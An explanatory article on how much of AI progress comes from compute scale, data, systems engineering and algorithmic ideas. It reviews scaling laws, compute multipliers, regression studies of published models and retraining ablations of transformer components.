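# How much of AI progress comes from scale, data, systems engineering and algorithmic ideas

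## What counts as scale, data, systems work and an algorithmic idea

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers feed it examples and adjust the parameters a little each time to bring its outputs closer to the right ones. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. Later stages, known together as post-training, shape how the model behaves and reasons.

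AI systems have improved enormously since the early 2010s. Over the same years, developers used more computing power, prepared better data, wrote software that gets more out of the hardware, and invented new methods. The new methods are the best known of these changes, but some researchers think they get too much credit and that engineering, systems and data work account for most of the gains.

In its strong form, that claim is that new ideas contribute little, and that almost any competent method would have ended up in about the same place with the same data and computing power. In its weak form, it is that ideas contribute something, possibly a lot, but less than people credit them with. Evidence can refute the strong form without refuting the weak one. For example, if someone retrains a current model with a decade-old architecture and gets a far worse result, ideas plainly matter, but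 data and computing power may still have mattered more. Either way, the answer depends on how researchers separate the sources of improvement, and they do so in different ways.

### Four sources of improvement

Scale means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can use more compute to train a larger model, to train on more text, or both. Data work is collecting, extracting, filtering, mixing, writing or generating training data. Systems work is the engineering that makes training run fast and reliably on given hardware. One measure of this is FLOP utilization, the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves.

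An algorithmic idea is a new method in a model's architecture, optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), training objective or scaling rule. It is narrower than a model recipe, which is the full set of architecture, optimizer and hyperparameter choices. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Tuning them can improve a recipe without any new algorithmic idea.

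Much of the literature divides the sources of AI progress only into training compute and everything else, and calls everything else "algorithmic progress", though "software progress" is the safer name. The research organisation Epoch AI includes data quality and training techniques in this category on its page *AI software progress*, and concedes in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the usual label is probably a misnomer. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of what the label covers is better data.

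AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought deep learning into the mainstream in 2012, combined scale, data, systems work and an algorithmic idea. Its data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed in 2009 with the help of gig workers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network on 1.3 million of these images in 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Its scale was 60 million parameters. The systems work was Alex Krizhevsky's code for graphics processors (GPUs), chips whose parallel design suits neural networks. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Krizhevsky extended an earlier program to run on more than one GPU and trained the network on two NVIDIA cards in a bedroom at his parents' house.

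The ideas included rectified linear units (ReLU) and dropout. A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, which keeps the learning signal from fading as it does with functions that flatten out at both ends. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network cannot rely on just a few of them. Even in this case, the contributions are hard to sort into categories. The paper's abstract presents both the ReLU-type neurons and the GPU code as ways to make training faster. Krizhevsky also spent about a year adjusting parameters and retraining, which improved the recipe without being an invention. Geoffrey Hinton summed up the project for the museum by saying that Ilya Sutskever thought they should do it and Krizhevsky "made it work".

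Later cases are harder to classify. FlashAttention, released by Stanford researchers in 2022, computes the same attention step (where a language model relates tokens to one another) with less traffic to and from the chip's memory. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues list it as an algorithmic improvement in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Byrnes classifies it as a hardware-specific optimization in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and notes that it apparently made some training setups three times faster. A measure that counts only operations misses nearly all of that speed-up.

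Systems work is also easy to count twice. Byrnes imagines a company that trains at 60% utilization, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the chips now wait for one another, and then does the engineering needed to return to 60%. The company would count that engineering twice if it recorded the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counted the full growth in compute from the new chips.

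Mixture-of-experts models are hard to classify as either an algorithmic idea or scale. They contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them, so the parameter count can grow much faster than the arithmetic per token. This is a new architecture and therefore an algorithmic idea, and Byrnes puts its saving at roughly twofold, perhaps threefold with the refinements in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. But Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), group it with FlashAttention among the changes that mainly made larger amounts of compute usable.

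Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. Some of it is a way of reusing the compute that trained that model, so it counts partly as compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, a reduction of more than thirty times. But BERT had to be trained first, and the two models together used about 103% of BERT's compute. Whether distillation counts as a huge efficiency gain or none at all depends on whether the teacher's training compute is included.

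### Loss, benchmark scores and compute multipliers

To compare these sources, researchers need a measure of how good a model is, and there are two main kinds. The first, loss, measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token as the next one, then average the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which represents the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

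Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that all AI developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI published some of its own figures with the proposal. The German site KIberblick reported in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the loss uses natural logarithms.

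Loss changes smoothly and takes little compute to measure, but it depends on the test text and captures little of the effect of post-training. The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index from the rival developer Anthropic. Loss is also a poor way to compare training datasets, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han therefore compared datasets by benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of questions, even though those scores are noisier.

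Benchmarks are also biased, because a dataset may raise a score by resembling the test rather than by making the model better in general. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a post by a co-author of one of the main retraining studies, raises this doubt about FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages that does well on the HellaSwag benchmark. The choice of measure therefore affects the result, because benchmarks can reward data work for targeting the test, while loss on general text can miss data work that makes a model better at particular tasks.

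Scaling laws connect loss to scale. The version that Ho and colleagues start from, which a team under Hoffmann published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. If α were 0.3, a model ten times larger would halve its penalty, and the next halving would take another factor of ten. Training compute is approximately 6ND, six operations per parameter per token.

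Developers can also use the formula to decide how to split a compute budget between N and D. Hoffmann's team found that developers had been training models that were too large for their data. Ho and colleagues calculate that the corrected split, known as Chinchilla scaling, reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models. It counts as an algorithmic idea because it is a new scaling rule, even though it changes only the ratio of N to D.

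A compute multiplier puts such improvements on one scale. Davidson and colleagues, who call it the compute-equivalent gain, describe how to measure it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Researchers train one model with compute C and another with the same compute plus the improvement, and record the performance of each. They then estimate C′, the compute the unimproved method would need to match the improved model's higher performance. The multiplier is C′/C. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to match what the new one does with 100, the multiplier is 3, and the new run has an effective compute of 300. More generally, effective compute is training compute times all the multipliers that developers have gained since some reference date.

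This accounting assumes that a multiplier is the same at every scale, which isn't true of some improvements. Byrnes offers a thought experiment about the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the compute of 2025 than at that of 2018, and nobody changed the algorithm in between. A study that tracks efficiency over time would record a further tenfold algorithmic gain, although only compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), suspect that much measured progress is scale-dependent in this way. Changes that keep a large training run from breaking down present the opposite problem. If the old method cannot reach the new performance with any amount of compute, C′ does not exist, and a comparison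 at small scale may show a multiplier close to 1 for a change that large models need.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose better data gives a compute multiplier of 8 and a better recipe gives a multiplier of 2. Multiplied together they give 16, which is four doublings, and data supplied three of them. Data's log share, meaning its share of the logarithm of the total, is therefore 75%, and the recipe's is 25%. It is also correct to say that data did four times as much, but that ratio suggests a split of 80% to 20% and makes the smaller factor look smaller than it is. The effect grows as the multipliers get larger. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's multiplier at about 7, out of a total of about 20,000 from all algorithmic progress over nine years. That is about 0.035% of the total as a plain fraction, but its log share is about 20%.

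Log shares work when each factor has the same effect whether or not the other is present, which is often not the case. For example, a model might score 20 on a benchmark, 30 with better data alone, 25 with a better recipe alone, and 45 with both. The joint gain of 25 points is larger than the separate gains of 10 and 5 combined, so each factor's apparent contribution depends on which came first.

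| Order of adding | Gain from data | Gain from recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Data, then recipe | 10 | 15 |
| Recipe, then data | 20 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 15 | 10 |

A Shapley decomposition, a method from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors can be added. Here it gives data 15 points and the recipe 10, for the full gain of 25. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component from the finished system, would show a loss of 20 points without the data and 15 without the recipe. Those losses add up to 35 because both include the 10 points that need both factors. The Shapley decomposition splits those 10 points equally, which is a convention chosen for fairness and doesn't reflect any fact about the model. The method also requires a training run for every combination of factors, so two factors take four runs and four factors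 take sixteen.

### Where the claim came from

Essays argued against the importance of new ideas well before anyone ran such experiments on language models. The best known is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It looks back over 70 years of AI research and argues that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods with human knowledge built in. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built what they knew into their programs. This improved results for a while, but programs that used search and learning on a larger scale later did better.

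"The Bitter Lesson" is a strong argument for scale but a weaker one against algorithmic ideas than its reputation suggests, because search and learning are themselves algorithmic ideas. Sutton criticizes ideas that stop helping once compute grows, and he advises looking for methods that keep improving with it. Someone who holds the weak form of the claim can agree with all of this, so the essay lends the strong form very little support.

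In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross (2016) argued for the importance of data. For six celebrated advances, he looked at how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
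| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were about eighteen years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, since the algorithms had already been published.

Wissner-Gross chose the six cases himself, however, and he dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. He counts an algorithm's age from the first publication of its ancestor, even though the winning system used a later variant. GoogLeNet's architecture, for example, was new in 2014. But he counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were last updated a year earlier. If he had counted from Wikipedia's launch in 2001, a central part of that data would be ten years old. The two essays also explain Deep Blue's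 victory differently, with Sutton crediting massive search on special hardware and Wissner-Gross crediting a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games.

In *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Morris reduces the field's recent history to four breakthroughs and ties each to a source of data that developers had not used at scale before. Deep neural networks learned from ImageNet, and transformers from the text of the web. Training on human feedback added people's judgements of answers, and reasoning models added verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Morris suggests that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that without the transformer some other architecture would probably have learned from the web instead. *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University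 and the company ModelBest, similarly describes AI's development as a series of shifts in how people organize and use data.

Morris hedges a good deal ("if you squint just a little"), and he in effect concedes part of his case when he writes that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet. If so, the text was already there and the new architecture made it usable, which is a reason to credit both. His best evidence comes from a group that spent about a year adjusting a non-transformer design until it matched a transformer on the same data. That shows that one good architecture can replace another, but not that the architectures of the 1990s would have been good enough.

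The deeper problem with all these histories is that inputs that need each other cannot be ranked by date. AlexNet can be compared with something close to a control group. In 2011 DanNet, a network of the same general type that also ran on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests, but on smaller datasets, and by Hsu's account it had little effect on the field. ImageNet had held two annual contests by then, and the best systems were making only marginal gains. Neither GPU-trained networks nor ImageNet did much for computer vision until AlexNet combined them. Ranking by date would credit ImageNet over the training algorithm, which dates from the 1980s. But Krizhevsky's multi-GPU code and dropout were both newer than ImageNet, so the same method would credit systems work or an algorithmic idea instead.

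Ranking by date uses one row of the Shapley table and ignores the other, so whichever factor arrives last gets credit for everything the combination made possible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks the useful counterfactual question of whether past algorithmic progress would have looked slower without the build-out of data centres. Answering it requires a comparison in which one input changes while the others stay fixed, which a list of breakthroughs doesn't provide.

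## Statistical studies of published models

With some kinds of software, researchers can easily change one input and keep the others fixed. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a group that ran new linear-programming solvers (programs for large planning and allocation problems) on old computers, and old solvers on new ones. Over about twenty years, the computers had become about 20 times faster, while the algorithms had improved by a factor of 9 for one class of problem and about 50 for another. Running the same test on neural networks requires retraining old designs, which is expensive, so most researchers have instead looked for patterns in the release dates, training compute and test results that developers had already published.

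These studies use two methods. In the threshold method, researchers fix a score, find the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. In the regression method, they fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date, and call any improvement of newer models over older ones with the same compute algorithmic progress. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this improvement to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to measured inputs and so attribute to technology.

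Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI applied the threshold method to image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold since 2012, halving every 16 months. Such estimates depend heavily on the target score. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for models that reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet and about three weeks for models that reach 88%. An old design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so new algorithms seem to save little. If it can't reach a hard score with any amount of compute, as may happen, nearly all the progress is attributed to new algorithms.

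### Image recognition and early language models

Erdil and Besiroglu used regression to avoid this problem. They collected more than a hundred image-recognition models and defined an effective compute budget, in logarithms, as

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

with a matching equation for the number of training images. Predicted accuracy is the product of two S-shaped functions, one for each budget, so a shortage of either holds it down. The ratio of α_year to α_compute shows how much compute a year of progress is worth. The two estimates were nearly equal (0.159 and 0.154), and after resampling the data the authors concluded that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

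They then used Shapley values to divide the gain in accuracy between pairs of well-known models. Algorithms account for 71% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, an architecture from a few years later, but only 25% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a much larger Google model. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the split for the whole period at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The 71% figure deserves more attention than the average, because AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 were both trained on ImageNet with the same number of images, so better data can hardly explain the share credited to algorithms. It is some of the best statistical evidence against the strong form of the claim that ideas add little, although it also includes tuning and other improvements to the training recipe.

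Ho and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2024. They gathered 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, most of them from published papers, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They took the scaling law from Hoffmann's team and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

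L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here Y is the year of release, Y₀ a reference year, and a and b the rates at which developers learned to get more from parameters and from data. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The researchers mostly left out E because their data were too noisy to estimate it. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit.

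By this estimate, software alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3. For 2014 to 2023, the paper uses a slightly faster rate, pooled from its ten best-performing equations, and estimates a software gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute therefore supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute and software 42%. The paper notes that the 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding a yearly rate and that no saving near that size was observed in its data.

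They also calculated Shapley shares of the improvement in perplexity, and software's share is smaller by this measure. Software accounts for 41% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but 7% of the gain from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Across all the pairs, scale accounts for 60 to 95%. Developers increased their compute budgets very quickly after 2018, and software's share falls when scale grows faster. The decline therefore does not show that researchers ran out of ideas, and the authors found no slowdown in the yearly rate of software progress.

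The uncertainty around the central estimate has since widened. The NeurIPS version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time. A recalculation with updated data in Epoch AI's 2026 essay, by the same lead author, gives 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the same central value of 3.

### Higher estimates from newer models

Both of these studies end before reasoning models, and post-training plays almost no part in them. Newer studies have to use benchmarks that measure more than text prediction, but most benchmarks last only a year or two before leading models approach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between the model's capability and the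 benchmark's difficulty. With 1,324 scores from 179 models, they could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

In this equation, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of everything else. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same algorithms and data. This clearly improves on the earlier regressions, because compute changes within such a family while the software stays the same. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

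The estimate depends heavily on k. The yearly factor is 4 with the value from Llama 2 and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. A low k means that extra compute helps little, so more of the observed improvement must come from software. The authors distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, and they give a full range of 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applies the threshold method again, to models from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of a dozen score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. The median slope is a 16-fold saving a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement is 57-fold. Estimates for individual levels range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest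 estimate comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with, by Epoch AI's estimate, far less compute, and Scher points out that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week. The slope stays very steep without Grok 3. A commenter on the post reasonably objected that a method whose results vary this much is unreliable. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

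Scher notes that these are rates of catch-up, meaning how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model with less compute. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much further the best developers get with the compute they have, may be slower, because developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of the model that got there first. Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. However, it did so in a mode that reasons at length before answering, and it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

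Epoch AI's 2026 essay lists these and other estimates, with error bars that together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guesses 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cited a range of 3 to 60, and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) found that sources still disagreed by an order of magnitude.

The disagreement bears on whether scale or everything else has contributed more. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, each estimate of software progress implies a different log share.

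| Estimate | Yearly saving from software | Software's log share |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 41% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 59% |
| Scher, median | 16× | 63% |
| Scher, weighted average | 57× | 72% |

The 80% interval in the Epoch AI essay runs from 2 to 50, which gives a share of 30% to 71%. Scher's rows probably overstate the share at the frontier, because they combine a rate of catch-up with the growth in compute of the largest models. Even without those rows, the estimates range from below 50% to above it.

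### Scale and developers in 809 models

The studies so far treat all developers as equally good at any given date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They assembled 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, left out reasoning models, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. Their regression is

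ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

where y is the score as a fraction and c the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which unlike the score itself has no ceiling. δ_t is an effect for each of three release periods, and the authors read it as progress that all developers share. ν_j is an effect for each developer, the "secret sauce" of the title, and ε is whatever is peculiar to one model.

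Ten times more compute adds β_c = 0.79 to the log-odds, so dividing another effect by β_c converts it into powers of ten of compute. The effect of the last period compared with the first is 0.69, which means that a developer at the end of the sample needed about 10^(0.69/0.79) = 7.5 times less compute than one at the beginning for the same score. By the same conversion, Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient as the small developers that serve as the baseline, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for date and compute, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

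Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition to divide up the variation in scores. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, release period and developer together explain about 21%, and factors specific to each model explain the remaining 47%. Compute's share rises to 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Across their samples, shared progress explains at most 10%, and developer effects explain between 14% and 34%.

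The result is very different at the frontier. The best model in the first period of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The authors estimate that scale accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They also break down the change in performance between the two, and do the same for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%.

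| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
| Change in log-odds from scale | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

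A factor's share of the variation depends on how much that factor differs within the group, which is why compute can explain a third of the variation among all models and more than the whole gain at the frontier. Two models with a tenfold difference in compute should be 0.79 apart in log-odds. The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from one developer corresponds to 1.27, which is easily enough to reverse their order. A 5,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to 2.9, far more than any other factor.

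The make-up of the sample also lowers compute's share. Of the 809 models, 770 come from an open leaderboard and descend from only 211 base models. Many are versions of the same base model, fine-tuned by other people. The dataset usually lists each version with its base model's compute, and compute cannot explain any difference between two versions listed with the same amount.

The 7.5-fold figure for shared progress is less reliable than it looks. In the paper's regression table, the effect of the middle period is 0.70 and that of the last is 0.69, so all of the progress comes between the first two periods. The figure also varies more between samples than it should if developers really shared the progress. The same conversion gives about 2-fold for the 122 models from major developers, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress, and about 50-fold for the larger half of those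 models.

### Correlated causes and guessed compute

All the regressions have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, which is difficult because developers adopted new methods and larger budgets together. Small recent models help. Large old models would help even more, but nobody trained a 2014 design with the compute of 2023, so the regressions have to extrapolate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the regressions can also credit software with gains that depended on rising compute. The retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such gains account for much of the 22,000-fold estimate.

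Differences between developers create a subtler error. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines the assumption by Ho and colleagues that software quality depends only on the date. In their equation, the rate of progress in the use of data is β_year/β, where β_year measures how much the loss falls with each year and β measures how much it falls with additional data. If developers with better methods feel less need for huge datasets, the weaker developers will have the largest ones, and additional data will look less useful than they are. The regression then underestimates β and, because β is the denominator, overestimates the rate of progress. If the better developers also have the larger datasets, the regression underestimates the rate.

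Whitfill doesn't know which of these holds, but one comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress. They found a β of about 0.04, while controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the overstatement is about ninefold, and a halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. A simulation with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues shows that even moderate selection distorts the estimate. If the true rate is 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between software quality and dataset size produces an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produces one of 93%. Ho concedes in the 2026 Epoch AI essay that the criticism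 is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

The later designs fix some of this. Comparing models within the Llama families removes the differences between developers but relies on only twelve models. Mertens and colleagues estimate a separate effect for each developer, but there is a 41-fold spread within developers, so the same selection can occur inside a company.

Many of the compute figures are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took the parameter and token counts of large proprietary models from a website that estimates them, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, while a commenter on Scher's post estimates about 2 × 10^26. With the lower figure and the same β_c, scale would supply 1.9 of the 2.5-point gain at the frontier, and the model would no longer look so inefficient for its size. The comparison also begins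 below the true frontier, since OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2 70B, in March 2023, within the first period of the study. This explains part of the 5,000-fold increase in compute in less than two years, which is far more than the usual fivefold growth per year would produce.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models from that website. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. Its log-odds were about 1.8 higher than those of Llama 2 70B, and scale accounted for 1.5 of that rise. But they put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, while the Epoch AI estimate that Scher uses for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, is 3.8 × 10^24, about 16 times lower. The higher figure probably comes from applying the formula 6ND to all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about one eighteenth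 of them for each token. With the lower figure and the same β_c, scale would contribute only about 0.5. An overestimate of compute would also help to explain why DeepSeek has the smallest developer effect of any major company in the study. Refitting the model with corrected figures might change the coefficients too, but until someone does that, the 80 to 90% share for scale at the frontier is less secure than the robustness check suggests.

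The threshold method is even more sensitive to such errors because it uses the model with the lowest compute at each level, so a large underestimate of a model's compute sets a false record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave savings of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

Benchmark targeting also makes software progress look faster than it is, because developers of newer models have had more opportunity to target benchmarks. Ho thinks only a slight correction is needed, since models generalize to some extent, but offers no way to measure it. The 2024 study is less susceptible to this bias because it used loss on ordinary text.

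### What the remainder contains

Even if someone solved all these problems and measured the remainder exactly, it would still combine better data, better recipes and new ideas in unknown proportions. Ho and colleagues say that if newer models need less data, their 2024 study cannot show whether the text is better or the algorithm learns more from the same text. In their preferred fit, most of the gain comes from more efficient use of data and little from more efficient use of parameters, which would be consistent with work on data being the cause. But Ho later reported that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result, while the estimated total gain stayed fairly stable.

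The developer effects also mix several sources of progress. Mertens and colleagues say that what they call "secret sauce" may include fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence. Microsoft's sixtyfold advantage could easily come mostly from data, since its Phi models are a leading example of training on synthetic text. The efficient small models in the study raise a similar problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs, and the 50-fold saving leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

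The regression can attribute gains from systems engineering to either scale or algorithms, depending on how compute was estimated. Erdil and Besiroglu used two methods, depending on what a paper reported. Sometimes they counted operations from the model's design and the number of training examples. If better code lets a developer perform more operations on the same chips, this method records more compute, and the regression attributes the gain to scale. In other cases they multiplied chip-hours by peak speed and often assumed a utilization of 30%. If better code had raised utilization to 45%, this method would not count the additional operations, and the regression would attribute the gain to algorithms. A large share for scale is therefore not evidence against the view that engineering drives progress, because engineering produced some of that scale.

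## Retraining old and new language models to account for the gains

Regressions can measure the remainder, but to find out what it contains, researchers have to rebuild old models and train them alongside new ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this with language models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to explain the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for roughly the decade to 2023. Gundlach's team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the first version of the paper, but have since revised that to about 3,360-fold. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives the old total, and second-hand accounts mostly use first-version figures too.

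### Small improvements tested one at a time

The group first trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. In each ablation they replaced one modern component with an older one and retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. They then compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a poor score (a perplexity of about 200), but it was the lowest that every version could reach.

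| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Activation function: GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Learning-rate schedule: any old one to any new one | under 1.05 |
| Normalization: after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Normalization: LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimizer: SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

Activation functions are the simple curves, such as ReLU, that a network applies to its intermediate results. Position encoding gives a transformer the order of the tokens, and normalization rescales the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. These are among the field's best-known refinements, and each reduced the compute needed by less than half.

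Together, the changes saved even less than their separate results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with the older GeLU activation function and the position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule of the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The predicted gain over the LSTM was 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

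The likely reason is that the parts of a modern model work best together. An old component does worse in a modern transformer than it did alongside other components of its time, so the gain measured by an ablation is partly due to the mismatch. Adding up ablations therefore overstates progress, but the size of the discrepancy is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from smooth curves fitted to many runs, while reading the gap off individual training curves gives 2.7, much closer to the prediction. The same method reduces the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer from 7.9 to 5.9.

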